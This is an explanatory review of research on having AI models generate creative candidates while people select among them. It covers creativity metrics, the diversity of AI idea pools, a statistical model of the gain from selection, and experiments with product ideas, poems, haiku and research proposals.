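# AI as generator, people as curators: the evidence on dividing creative work

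## What does it mean for AI to generate and people to curate?

Generative AI models can produce hundreds of versions of a text, image or design in the time a person needs to finish one. A common proposal for creative work is to have the model produce options and have a person, the curator, choose among them and fit the choice to its purpose. Each idea, text, image or design that the curator may keep or discard is a candidate, and the candidates together form a pool.

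Suppose a product team wants something new to sell to college students for less than $50. It asks a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, for 100 ideas and keeps three. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues made a similar request to OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2023 and got pools of 100 ideas, each about 70 words long (*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, 2026). In the product team's case, the model generates the ideas, and the team selects from them by comparing the candidates and keeping a few. The team also contextualises the ideas it keeps, adapting them to facts the model didn't have. One idea in the study was the "Hydration Harness", a strap that connects a water bottle to a backpack. A team that liked it might redesign the strap because its supplier can mould plastic but cannot sew, or because the campus shop hangs all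 its stock on pegs.

How much contextualising is left for people depends on the prompt. The team could include both facts in its request, and the model could then work with them. People still have to supply whatever nobody has written down. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, give the example of lead users, whose needs are so extreme that existing products have failed them and who have learned by practice what would work. They argue that a model trained on text probably cannot substitute for that knowledge.

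The work can also be divided in other ways. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and placed one person in each role in turn while AI filled the rest. Terwiesch and colleagues also tried having people supply the problem and the model propose solutions. Still, most research systems have used the model as the generator. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that LLMs were used mostly to generate and refine ideas, and much less to evaluate many ideas and select among them.

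### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both original and effective, meaning new and useful. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) illustrates why both are needed with the examples of an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal.

Many experiments ignore what this definition implies for scoring. If a researcher adds or averages the two ratings, high originality can make up for a complete lack of usefulness, and the cinderblock aeroplane gets a middling score. Kim and Runco propose multiplying instead. With originality O and usefulness U each on a scale from 0 to 1, their score is C = O^β × U^α, where the weights α and β add up to 1. With equal weights this is the square root of O × U, so a product rated 0.5 on both gets a score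 of 0.5, and a product rated 1 on originality and 0 on usefulness gets 0. The weights can change with the task, so a vaccine team would weight usefulness heavily, while a painter would give it almost no weight.

Some scholars would add surprise as a third requirement. Kim and Runco also discuss intentionality. If it is required, anything made by AI alone scores zero, however new or useful it is. Experiments that compare people with AI have to leave intentionality out, because it would decide the result in advance.

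The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished divergent thinking, which produces many possible responses to an open question, from convergent thinking, which homes in on one. The proposal to generate and curate more or less assigns divergent thinking to the model and convergent thinking to the curator. But *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, a 2025 paper, describes the two as interwoven, with people probably drawing on both during creative work. A curator who redesigns the bottle strap, for example, is having ideas as well as judging them. Whether people judge ideas equally well after they stop generating them is an empirical question.

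### How one model yields many candidates

An LLM computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling. A different draw early on can send the text somewhere else, so the same prompt gives different results on different runs. (Image generators get their variety in a similar way, typically by starting each picture from fresh random noise.)

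A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. If one word is three times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is nine times as likely at temperature 0.5 and only about 1.7 times as likely at temperature 2. In general, temperature T raises the ratio to the power 1/T. Changing the temperature can add only limited variety. Terwiesch and colleagues scored the diversity of 100-idea pools on a scale where a pool of identical ideas would get 0. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.62 at temperature 0 and 0.68 at temperature 1, and above 1 its output often turned into nonsense. A pool of ideas that business students produced before such tools were common scored 0.77.

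Changing the prompt did more. The score rose to 0.76 when the researchers had GPT-4o write for randomly chosen personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts, and to 0.74 when they added random design constraints ("the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope"). Mixing ideas from four companies' models also gave 0.76. Asking for one idea per session, in 100 separate sessions, cut the score to 0.45. When a model writes a list, the text it continues includes its earlier ideas, which probably steers it away from repeats, but each new session starts from the same probabilities. A large pool can therefore hold far fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of a machine-learning workshop, also notes this sameness across models from different makers.

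Generating one more idea with AI costs almost nothing. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that a human idea usually costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, counting meeting time, travel and overheads. But reading an idea takes as long as it always did. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about half an hour to read a hundred 70-word ideas and nearly five hours to read a thousand, not counting the time to compare them.

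### How studies score the results

Most experiments on this subject draw on a small set of measures. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that used several of them. About 490 people, most with help from GPT-4.1, thought up new uses for car parts such as sensors and steering wheels.

**Expert ratings.** In the Consensual Assessment Technique, people who know the field score every work independently. The car experiment used four raters from a carmaker's innovation department, who scored each idea for originality and usefulness. Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is conventionally considered good. But that figure describes the average of all four raters. It implies a reliability of only about 0.27 for a single rater, and a curator is usually a single rater. Some of the disagreement is error, and some is taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark*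 (2026) draws on roughly 15,000 judgments of AI-made creative work by professionals, and what they valued varied by domain, by criterion and in some cases by person. An average score hides these differences. The car experiment also averaged originality with usefulness, so Kim and Runco's objection applies to it. Even so, expert scores are generally a better guide than people's scores of their own work, which tend to be too high or too low. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, used the expert scores when a study offered both.

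**Purchase intent.** Researchers can ask potential buyers to rate product ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues had about 20 college-age people rate each idea on five steps from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", converted the steps to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and took the mean. They chose this measure because earlier research had found it the best early indicator of a product's later value. But respondents only say whether they would buy an imagined product, without spending any money. Their purchase intent also had almost no relationship with rated novelty across the study's 400 ideas (the correlation was about −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). De Freitas and colleagues add that consumers cannot put into words a preference for something they have never encountered. In 2006, for example, nobody was asking for a phone that works by swiping. Purchase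 intent may therefore be least reliable for the most original ideas.

**Semantic distance.** To measure the diversity of a pool of texts, researchers use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The pool's diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs. A book holder and a laptop riser have similar embeddings because both are adjustable stands for tired readers, while the bottle strap's embedding is far from both. The same calculation measures collective diversity, which is how much different people's works differ from one another.

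Diversity in this sense is a property of a set of ideas, and it doesn't measure quality, since a pool of gibberish could score very well. The score might also reflect wording more than content. To check, Terwiesch and colleagues had an LLM rephrase all 400 ideas. Between 80 and 90 percent of the gap between the students and GPT-4 remained, so in that study at least, the difference lay mostly in the ideas themselves. Singla and colleagues raise a more general doubt. Psychologists built the standard creativity tests for people, and nobody has yet shown that a high score means the same thing when a model gets it.

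The **NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)**, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, is the usual questionnaire for measuring cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. Researchers often shorten it; the car experiment kept only the questions on mental demand and effort. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) traces the index to the cockpit, where workload mattered because pilots had to stay alert. Low scores are harder to interpret in creative work. Low effort may mean that the AI took over the drudgery, or that the person stopped thinking and accepted whatever it produced, a risk that *Partnering with Generative AI* calls algorithmic loafing. The overall score can also hide changes, because a tool that lowers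 effort but raises frustration can leave it the same.

### Better than whom?

Suppose experts score a person's work at 5 out of 10, an AI's at 7, and the work they produce together at 6. This is augmentation, because the person does better with the AI than alone. But the AI alone still produces the best result. Complementarity requires the pair to do better than either one working alone, which here means scoring above 7.

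*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two real examples from a single earlier experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent. Both tasks show augmentation, because the combination did better than people alone, but only the bird task shows complementarity (which the paper calls synergy), because the combination also did better than the AI alone. Neither task is creative, but the same comparisons apply to creative work.

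The right standard depends on the decision. Augmentation is enough if a person must do the job anyway, for legal or ethical reasons or because the work is supposed to be theirs. An employer deciding whether to pay a curator at all needs to know whether there is complementarity. For curating, "AI alone" may mean either one candidate drawn at random from the pool, which a curator can beat with only modest judgement, or the candidate that an AI judge ranks highest.

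Researchers convert differences to effect sizes so they can compare studies that use different scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and one group averages 0.6 points higher, d is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, a random work from the higher group would outscore a random work from the lower one about 64 times in 100. Hedges' g is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Both measures compare averages, but a team that keeps three ideas out of 100 cares about how good the best ideas are.

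### The case for and the case against

The argument for having AI generate and people curate starts with AI's ability to produce many ideas at low cost. A product team benefits mainly from its best idea and loses nothing by discarding the bad ones, so more candidates should yield a better winner, provided someone can recognise it. People are supposed to do this because they can judge quality and know the buyers, the budget and what the supplier can't make.

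De Freitas and colleagues give reasons to doubt nearly every step of the proposal. People who say they want creative ideas tend to mark down novel ones as risky or impractical. Readers can also mistake an LLM's fluent writing for merit. Reading a model's suggestions may cause fixation, in which people stick to the features of an example or first idea and miss ideas they would otherwise have had. Evaluators with too many ideas to review fall back on shortcuts that favour the familiar, so the large supply of ideas that makes the proposal attractive could also impair the judgement it relies on.

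Experiments can test all of these claims, but evidence that AI generates good ideas doesn't show that people select well among them. Terwiesch and colleagues advise managers to generate ideas at scale and then select, but they studied only the generating, and they acknowledge that a great idea is wasted if the team picks a mediocre one.

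## Why should choosing from many candidates give a better result?

Choosing from many candidates helps because some are much better than others, and a team can throw the rest away. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) contrasts this with manufacturing. A factory would rather make 100 good units than one superb unit and 99 that have to be scrapped. A company looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 good ones, because it will develop only a few.

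If each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, the quality of the chosen idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average, how much they vary in quality, and how well someone can tell the good ones from the bad.

A larger set of independent ideas is more likely to include a good one. Suppose only one idea in 50 is good enough to develop. Ten ideas then have an 18 percent chance of including at least one such idea, and 100 have an 87 percent chance.

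More variation in quality also improves the best candidate. Suppose one group's ideas average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another group's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random idea from the first group is probably better than one from the second. But if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 7.5 for the first group and about 8.3 for the second. The second group also has worse failures, but these don't harm a company that discards them.

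### How much does choosing gain?

That calculation assumes that the company can recognise its best idea. A real curator has only an impression of each candidate's quality. Selection accuracy, written r, is the correlation between those impressions and the candidates' true quality, and it ranges from 0 for worthless judgement to 1 for perfect judgement. If impressions and true quality both follow bell curves, a candidate that the curator judges to be one standard deviation above the pool's average is, on average, actually r standard deviations above it.

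Suppose the curator keeps the top-rated of n candidates. On average that candidate looks e standard deviations better than the rest of the pool, where e is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by r converts apparent quality into real quality, and multiplying by σ, the standard deviation of quality in the pool, puts the result in the original units:

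expected gain over a random pick = r × σ × e

The table shows the gain in standard deviations.

| Selection accuracy | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| r = 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

At r = 0.3, enlarging the pool from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, from 0.46 to 0.97. Doubling the curator's accuracy to r = 0.6 with only 10 candidates raises the gain nearly as much, to 0.92, and the curator has 990 fewer ideas to read.

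If quality follows a bell curve, enlarging the pool brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 100 candidates raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. But quality may not follow a bell curve. Girotra and colleagues prefer a family of distributions that can have longer upper tails, and they report that it fits data from real organisations reasonably well. In one member of that family, the Gumbel distribution, every tenfold increase in the pool raises the expected quality of the best idea by the same 1.8 standard deviations. Large pools are therefore worth more in fields where a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest, provided that someone can identify them.

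Raising the pool's average quality improves the chosen candidate by the same amount on average, even if the choice is random, but the benefit of a larger or more varied pool is multiplied by r. With r = 0.3, raising the average by half a standard deviation improves the result about as much as going from 10 candidates to 1,000.

In an experiment by Girotra and colleagues, poor selection cancelled much of the benefit of better ideas. Forty-four students, in groups of four, spent half an hour inventing sports or dormitory products. A group produced about 28 ideas when its members spent the first ten minutes alone, and 12 when they worked together throughout. Independent raters scored the business value of the group's five best ideas at 6.0 out of 10 when members began alone, and 5.2 when they did not. But the five ideas the groups picked themselves scored 4.6 and 4.8, close to the average of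 all their ideas. On purchase intent, the groups' picks were still slightly better when members began alone. The groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated at less than 0.2 with the raters' scores.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a curator with r = 0.3 judges the winning candidate to be 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its true quality is, on average, only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average, because a winner usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the curator overrated it. In this case, the winner has about a one in five chance of being worse than the pool's average.

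Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it gets worse as the pool grows. With 10 candidates, the winner looks 1.54 standard deviations above average but is really 0.46 above, so the curator overrates it by 1.08. With 1,000 candidates, the curator overrates the winner by 2.27. The larger pool still gives a better winner, but a team that budgets according to its first impression will be more disappointed. A fresh judgement of the finalists by someone who didn't choose them gives a fairer estimate.

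Average ratings from large panels also regress toward the mean. Terwiesch and colleagues had about 20 people rate each of 200 student product ideas in its original wording, and about 20 others rate a version reworded by an LLM. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.53. An idea rated two standard deviations above average in one version would, on average, be only about 1.1 above in the other. The rewording and chance probably each explain some of the difference.

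### When candidates resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the candidates' qualities vary independently, but candidates from one source may share a weakness. For example, if all 100 ideas in a pool are gadgets for tidying a desk, and students don't care about tidy desks, every idea in the pool is worse for it.

To allow for this, split each candidate's quality into a part common to the whole pool and a part of its own. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the variance that comes from the common part, which is also the correlation between the qualities of any two candidates. Choosing can't improve the common part, because every candidate has the same amount of it. The individual parts have a variance of (1 − ρ) × σ², so their standard deviation is σ × √(1 − ρ), and the gain becomes:

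expected gain = r × σ × √(1 − ρ) × e

The gain halves when ρ = 0.75. At r = 0.3, a thousand such candidates give a gain of 0.49, barely more than the 0.46 from ten independent ones. Even 0.49 may be too high, because it assumes the curator's accuracy stays at 0.3. If the curator's errors stay the same size while the real differences between candidates shrink, accuracy falls to about 0.16. The gain from 100 candidates is then about 0.19, compared with 0.75 if they were independent.

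Most studies of AI pools measure how similar the texts are rather than ρ. Girotra and colleagues argue that the two should be related, because ideas that meet a similar need or use a similar solution are likely to be about equally good. But an average text similarity of 0.4 does not mean that ρ is 0.4.

### How good are AI candidates?

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas that MBA students submitted for a product-design course in 2021 with 200 from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For half of the GPT-4 ideas, they gave the model the same assignment as the students. For the other half, they added six well-rated ideas from earlier students as examples.

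The students' ideas had an average purchase intent of 40.4 percent. GPT-4's ideas averaged 46.4 percent without examples and 49.3 percent with them, though the difference between the two GPT-4 pools could be due to chance. Of the 40 highest-scoring ideas (the top tenth), 5 came from students, 15 from GPT-4 without examples and 20 from GPT-4 with them. GPT-4 therefore produced seven times as many of the top ideas as the students did, from the same number of ideas overall.

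GPT-4 was ahead across the whole distribution, which doesn't imply a special talent for outstanding ideas. Its lead was 10.6 percentage points at the 5th percentile, 5.8 at the median and 8.0 at the 90th percentile. A modest shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. If two groups of equal size have bell curves with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart, the higher group will have more than six times as many members in the combined top tenth as the lower group.

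Better sales copy cannot explain GPT-4's lead of six to nine points. The researchers had an LLM reword the 200 student ideas in GPT-4's style without adding details, and a new panel rated both versions. The reworded ideas scored 0.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). The researchers note that MBA students may pitch unusually well, so GPT-4's wording might still give it an advantage over other people.

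The second panel also gave the students' original ideas a higher average than the first panel had, 55.6 percent compared with 40.4 percent. The first panel saw them mixed with GPT-4's ideas, which may have made them look worse by comparison. Whatever the reason, purchase intent is a poor guide to absolute demand, so it makes sense to compare scores only within one panel.

Another panel rated GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel, at 36.7 and 36.1 percent for its two pools against 40.6 percent for the students' ideas. The researchers then split all 400 ideas at the median on novelty and on purchase intent. Students and GPT-4 each produced 48 ideas above the median on both, so a curator looking for ideas that were both new and wanted would have found as many from GPT-4 as from the students. GPT-4 had many more ideas that were above the median only on purchase intent (74 against 30), and the students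 had more that were above it only on novelty (69 against 34).

### How much do AI candidates repeat one another?

The students' ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples and 0.43 when it was. Terwiesch and colleagues applied the same measure to data from three earlier experiments with GPT-3 or GPT-4. The tasks were to find new uses for objects, to imagine the consequences of unusual events, and to propose problems and solutions for a circular economy. In all 16 comparisons, including those from their own data, the AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas. The gap ranged from small (d = 0.38, for GPT-3 on new uses) to very large (d = 5.5, for one way of prompting GPT-4 in the circular-economy task).

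Cosine similarity may exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are than an LLM's. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because their wording differed, while an LLM's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both had sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues instead sorted fitness ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, and counted the combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 combinations, and 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 89. People's ideas were still clearly more diverse, but cosine similarity made the gap look two to three times as large.

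Almost all of the difference was between sessions. Within a session, GPT-4o added new categories as quickly as a person did, about one per idea. But its sessions started with similar ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, and those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. With a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, the figure fell to 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so separate users of that model would begin with almost the same idea.

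This seems to conflict with Terwiesch and colleagues, who found that most later models gave more diverse pools than the GPT-4 of March 2023. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, scored 0.76 for diversity, compared with 0.77 for the students. But the researchers drew each model's ideas from lists of 100, and a model can write a varied list while starting every list in the same way. The results were also uneven, as OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.50 and suggested a disproportionate number of desk organisers.

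Even a varied list eventually repeats itself. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) had a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,200 product ideas in one session, and counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.8. With an ordinary prompt, 13.8 percent were repeats. From this rate they estimated a total supply of about 3,700 distinct ideas. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how often they catch marked fish again.

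Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found far more repetition. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each topic. After removing duplicates, they had only about 200 (5 percent) left per topic, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Both studies used a similarity threshold of 0.8, but with different embedding models, so their repeat rates are not strictly comparable. The task probably matters too, because each research topic was much narrower than "something for college students" and every prompt contained the same six example ideas.

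Duplicates reduce the number of distinct candidates much more than they reduce the gain from choosing. The expected maximum is about 3.62 for 4,000 independent candidates and 2.75 if only 200 are distinct. At r = 0.3, the gain falls from 1.09 to 0.82, so a pool that loses 95 percent of its candidates keeps three quarters of the gain. Duplicates are a bigger problem for the curator, who has to read each idea 20 times in slightly different forms unless software removes them first. Removing duplicates doesn't correct a weakness that all 200 distinct ideas share.

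### Making the pool more varied

Random personas, random design constraints and mixing several companies' models all brought AI pools close to the students' diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several other remedies on GPT-4o, which scored 0.68 with an ordinary prompt:

- **Problems from people.** The model took the problem behind each of 100 student ideas and proposed a different solution. Diversity rose to 0.74.
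- **Chain-of-thought prompting.** The model drafted ten ideas at a time, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then wrote them up. Diversity rose only to 0.70.
- **Irrelevant text.** A random Shakespeare sonnet before the request gave 0.69.
- **Repeated revision.** The researchers asked the model twice to make each idea bolder. Diversity fell to 0.58, partly because many products acquired a scent.

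Chain-of-thought prompting had worked much better for Meincke and colleagues. It cut the average similarity of a 100-idea pool to 0.26, compared with 0.24 for students' ideas. They used a different model and had it compare all 100 titles at once, which may explain the better result. The advantage of chain-of-thought prompting disappeared after about 750 ideas, as new ideas began to run out.

Stranger prompts did not reliably help either. When Terwiesch and colleagues replaced varied student personas with Martian colonists and sentient clouds, the pool became less diverse. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as requiring a product to work on the summit of Everest or fit inside a walnut shell. Impossible constraints, such as requiring a product to run on happiness, did worse.

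Deng and colleagues offer an explanation. A persona gives the session a different starting point, and it doesn't matter whether the person is creative. Their 99 randomly chosen personas, who included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, led GPT-4o to 208 combinations, the same number as real people. With 99 noted fitness innovators, whom the model probably associates with one another, it reached only 164. (The newer gpt-5.6-sol showed a smaller difference between the two kinds of persona.)

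A persona stays in the prompt, which makes the ideas within a session more alike. Chain-of-thought prompting counteracts this. When Deng and colleagues combined the two methods in a second experiment, the model's ideas were more diverse than people's. Low diversity therefore results from how people usually prompt these models, not from a fixed limit on what the models can do.

More variety doesn't guarantee a better choice. Terwiesch and colleagues scored these modified pools for diversity but not for purchase intent. Meincke and colleagues warn that a pool can become more diverse by including worse ideas, such as a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart. Even a small drop in average quality can cancel the benefit of variety. In the formula, with 100 candidates and r = 0.3, reducing ρ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the gain from 0.53 to 0.65 standard deviations. If the prompt that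 increases variety also lowers the pool's average quality by more than 0.12 standard deviations, the team ends up with a worse idea.

### What does a larger pool still miss?

Because AI ideas take so little effort to produce, a team could skip these remedies and ask for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by finding the nearest match for each of the 200 student ideas in a pool of GPT-4o ideas, with distance measured as one minus the cosine similarity. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

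The researchers describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52. Meincke and colleagues, who used the same embedding model, found a similarity of 0.55 between a phone-charging wristband and a belt with storage pockets. So even among 1,000 AI ideas, the closest match to a typical student idea is probably a different product, although differences in writing style account for some of the distance.

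The missing ideas may not be much of a loss. In the earlier comparison with GPT-4, purchase intent for student ideas was about three points lower for every 0.1 of extra distance from any AI idea. The more distant ideas were not rated significantly more or less novel. But purchase intent may understate the value of the most unfamiliar ones.

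## Does adding a human curator improve on AI alone or people alone?

To measure what a curator adds, researchers need to compare work that a person selected from a model's output with unselected work from the same model, using raters who don't know which is which. Two experiments with poems did this. Their models are now outdated, but both experiments measured the effect of selection on its own.

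### Choosing among AI poems

OpenAI released GPT-2, a distant predecessor of GPT-4, in 2019. For *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave it the first two lines of poems by professional writers such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several poems from each opening. One group of judges saw the poem from each set that the two researchers agreed was best, while another group saw one drawn at random. Each judge read ten pairs, each pairing a professional's poem with one by GPT-2, and picked the poem they liked more.

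The 384 judges mostly preferred the professionals' poems. GPT-2's poems won 3.31 comparisons out of 10 when picked at random and 3.77 when picked by people (p = 0.005). An even match would give 5, so human selection closed about a quarter of the gap with the professionals. The improvement was small, at about 0.28 standard deviations. Half the judges knew which poem in each pair came from GPT-2, and this made no significant difference to their preferences.

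Choosing the poems had about twice as large an effect on whether they passed as human (d = 0.62) as on how much people liked them. Another 185 people tried to say which poem in each pair a person had written, and could earn €0.50 for getting it right. They were right 6.55 times in 10 when the GPT-2 poems were random and 5.37 times when they were chosen. Guessing would give 5, and 5.37 is not clearly above that (p = 0.07). Choosing may have done less for liking because a chooser can easily discard a poem that lapses into nonsense, but cannot find a poem as good as Angelou's if GPT-2 has not written one.

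In their first study, which used a smaller version of GPT-2, Köbis and Mossink chose all the AI poems themselves and matched them with poems that amateurs had written in about 11 minutes. The amateurs' poems still won 57 percent of the comparisons. The two studies had 830 participants in total, but only the second compared chosen AI poems with random ones.

Jimpei Hitsuwari and three colleagues at Kyoto University made a similar comparison with haiku from an AI system built at Hokkaido University. Kyoto University's *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022) explains that three judges first rated AI haiku. The researchers used 20 that the judges rated highly as the chosen set and drew another 20 at random. The human haiku came from a saijiki, a seasonal almanac of published haiku. Then 385 other people scored 40 haiku each, half of them by AI.

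Jiji Press' *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022) reports that AI haiku chosen by people averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.15 for professional haiku and 4.14 for AI haiku drawn at random. The chosen haiku outscored both, which meets the definition of complementarity, at least if "AI alone" means a haiku drawn at random.

The result probably overstates what a lone curator would achieve, because three people did the choosing and some of their errors would have cancelled out. Averaging the judgments of three experts like those in the car-parts experiment would raise reliability from about 0.27 to 0.53. Accuracy grows with the square root of reliability, so three such judges would gain about 40 percent more from the same pool than one would.

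Kyoto University notes that the choosers and most of the 385 raters were haiku novices, and that experienced poets might judge quite differently. Novices had therefore picked the AI haiku before other novices scored them, but had not picked the published haiku. A curator who shares the audience's taste has a real advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that the AI haiku were better by the standards of haiku poets.

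Raters gave lower scores to the haiku they believed AI had written, although they could not tell AI haiku from human ones. Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022) attributes this to algorithm aversion, an unconscious bias against work by machines. The raters may instead have guessed "AI" whenever they disliked a haiku, which would produce the same pattern.

### Does choosing matter less as models improve?

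Poems from a later model did well without human selection. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they used the first five poems it wrote for each poet, regardless of quality. The 1,634 people who tried to tell these poems from the poets' own did slightly worse than chance.

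A further 696 people rated a selection of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024) reports that people who were told nothing about the authorship preferred the AI poems. The researchers told others that the poems were by AI or by people, regardless of who wrote them. Those told "AI" gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities. Because the researchers assigned these labels at random, this is much better evidence of algorithm aversion than the haiku guesses.

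Unselected AI poems did better against human poems in each successive study. GPT-2's random poems did much worse than human ones, the random haiku did about as well as the professionals', and ChatGPT's unselected poems did better. This trend alone doesn't establish that curation is becoming less important, because it only compares AI poems with human ones. Porter and Machery had no set of human-selected AI poems, so their study cannot show how much a curator would have added.

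The studies also differ in language, poetic form, raters and the questions raters answered, and the human poets they included were not equally popular with general readers. Nine in ten of Porter and Machery's participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis agrees with their suggestion that such readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand, and argues that Longfellow or Kipling might have done better against ChatGPT than Plath or T. S. Eliot. He finds the AI poems banal, and shows that a simple rule about stanzas and rhyme schemes correctly identifies about 88 percent of the poems. General readers' preference still matters if they are the intended audience, but it is a poor measure of how much the model had improved at writing poetry.

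In theory, how much a curator helps depends on what they are choosing for. Suppose a poem only has to be free of nonsense, and one in five passes. A poem picked at random will pass 20 percent of the time, while a careful reader given five poems has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. If nine in ten of a better model's poems pass, choosing can add at most 10 percentage points. A curator who mainly removes failures can therefore add less as models improve.

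A curator who is looking for the best candidate may not become less useful as models improve. The gain from choosing does not depend on the pool's average quality, so a better model reduces it only if its candidates differ less in quality or are harder for the curator to tell apart, both of which are possible.

To settle the question, researchers would need to give an old model and a new one the same task, take a chosen set and a random set of outputs from each, and have comparable raters score all four sets. If choosing improved the old model's work by 0.28 standard deviations, as it did with GPT-2, and the new model's work by half as much, the researchers would need about 1,600 raters per set, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

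### Research ideas chosen by an expert

Si and colleagues gave their curator a harder task than beating a random draw. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to each write one research proposal. The researchers had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average, and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics.

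In one condition, Claude also ranked its own ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and the researchers took those that won most often. In the other AI condition, the paper's first author, Chenglei Si, chose the best ideas by hand. Each condition had 49 ideas. An LLM put all the ideas into the same writing style, and 79 researchers reviewed them on scales from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

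| Average score | Experts' ideas | AI ideas ranked by AI | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The ideas that Claude ranked highest were significantly more novel than the experts' ideas, but not significantly better overall. The ideas that Si chose were significantly better overall than the experts' ideas when the researchers treated each review as a separate observation (p = 0.04) and when they compared scores within each reviewer (p = 0.01). In the third main test, which counted each idea once, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

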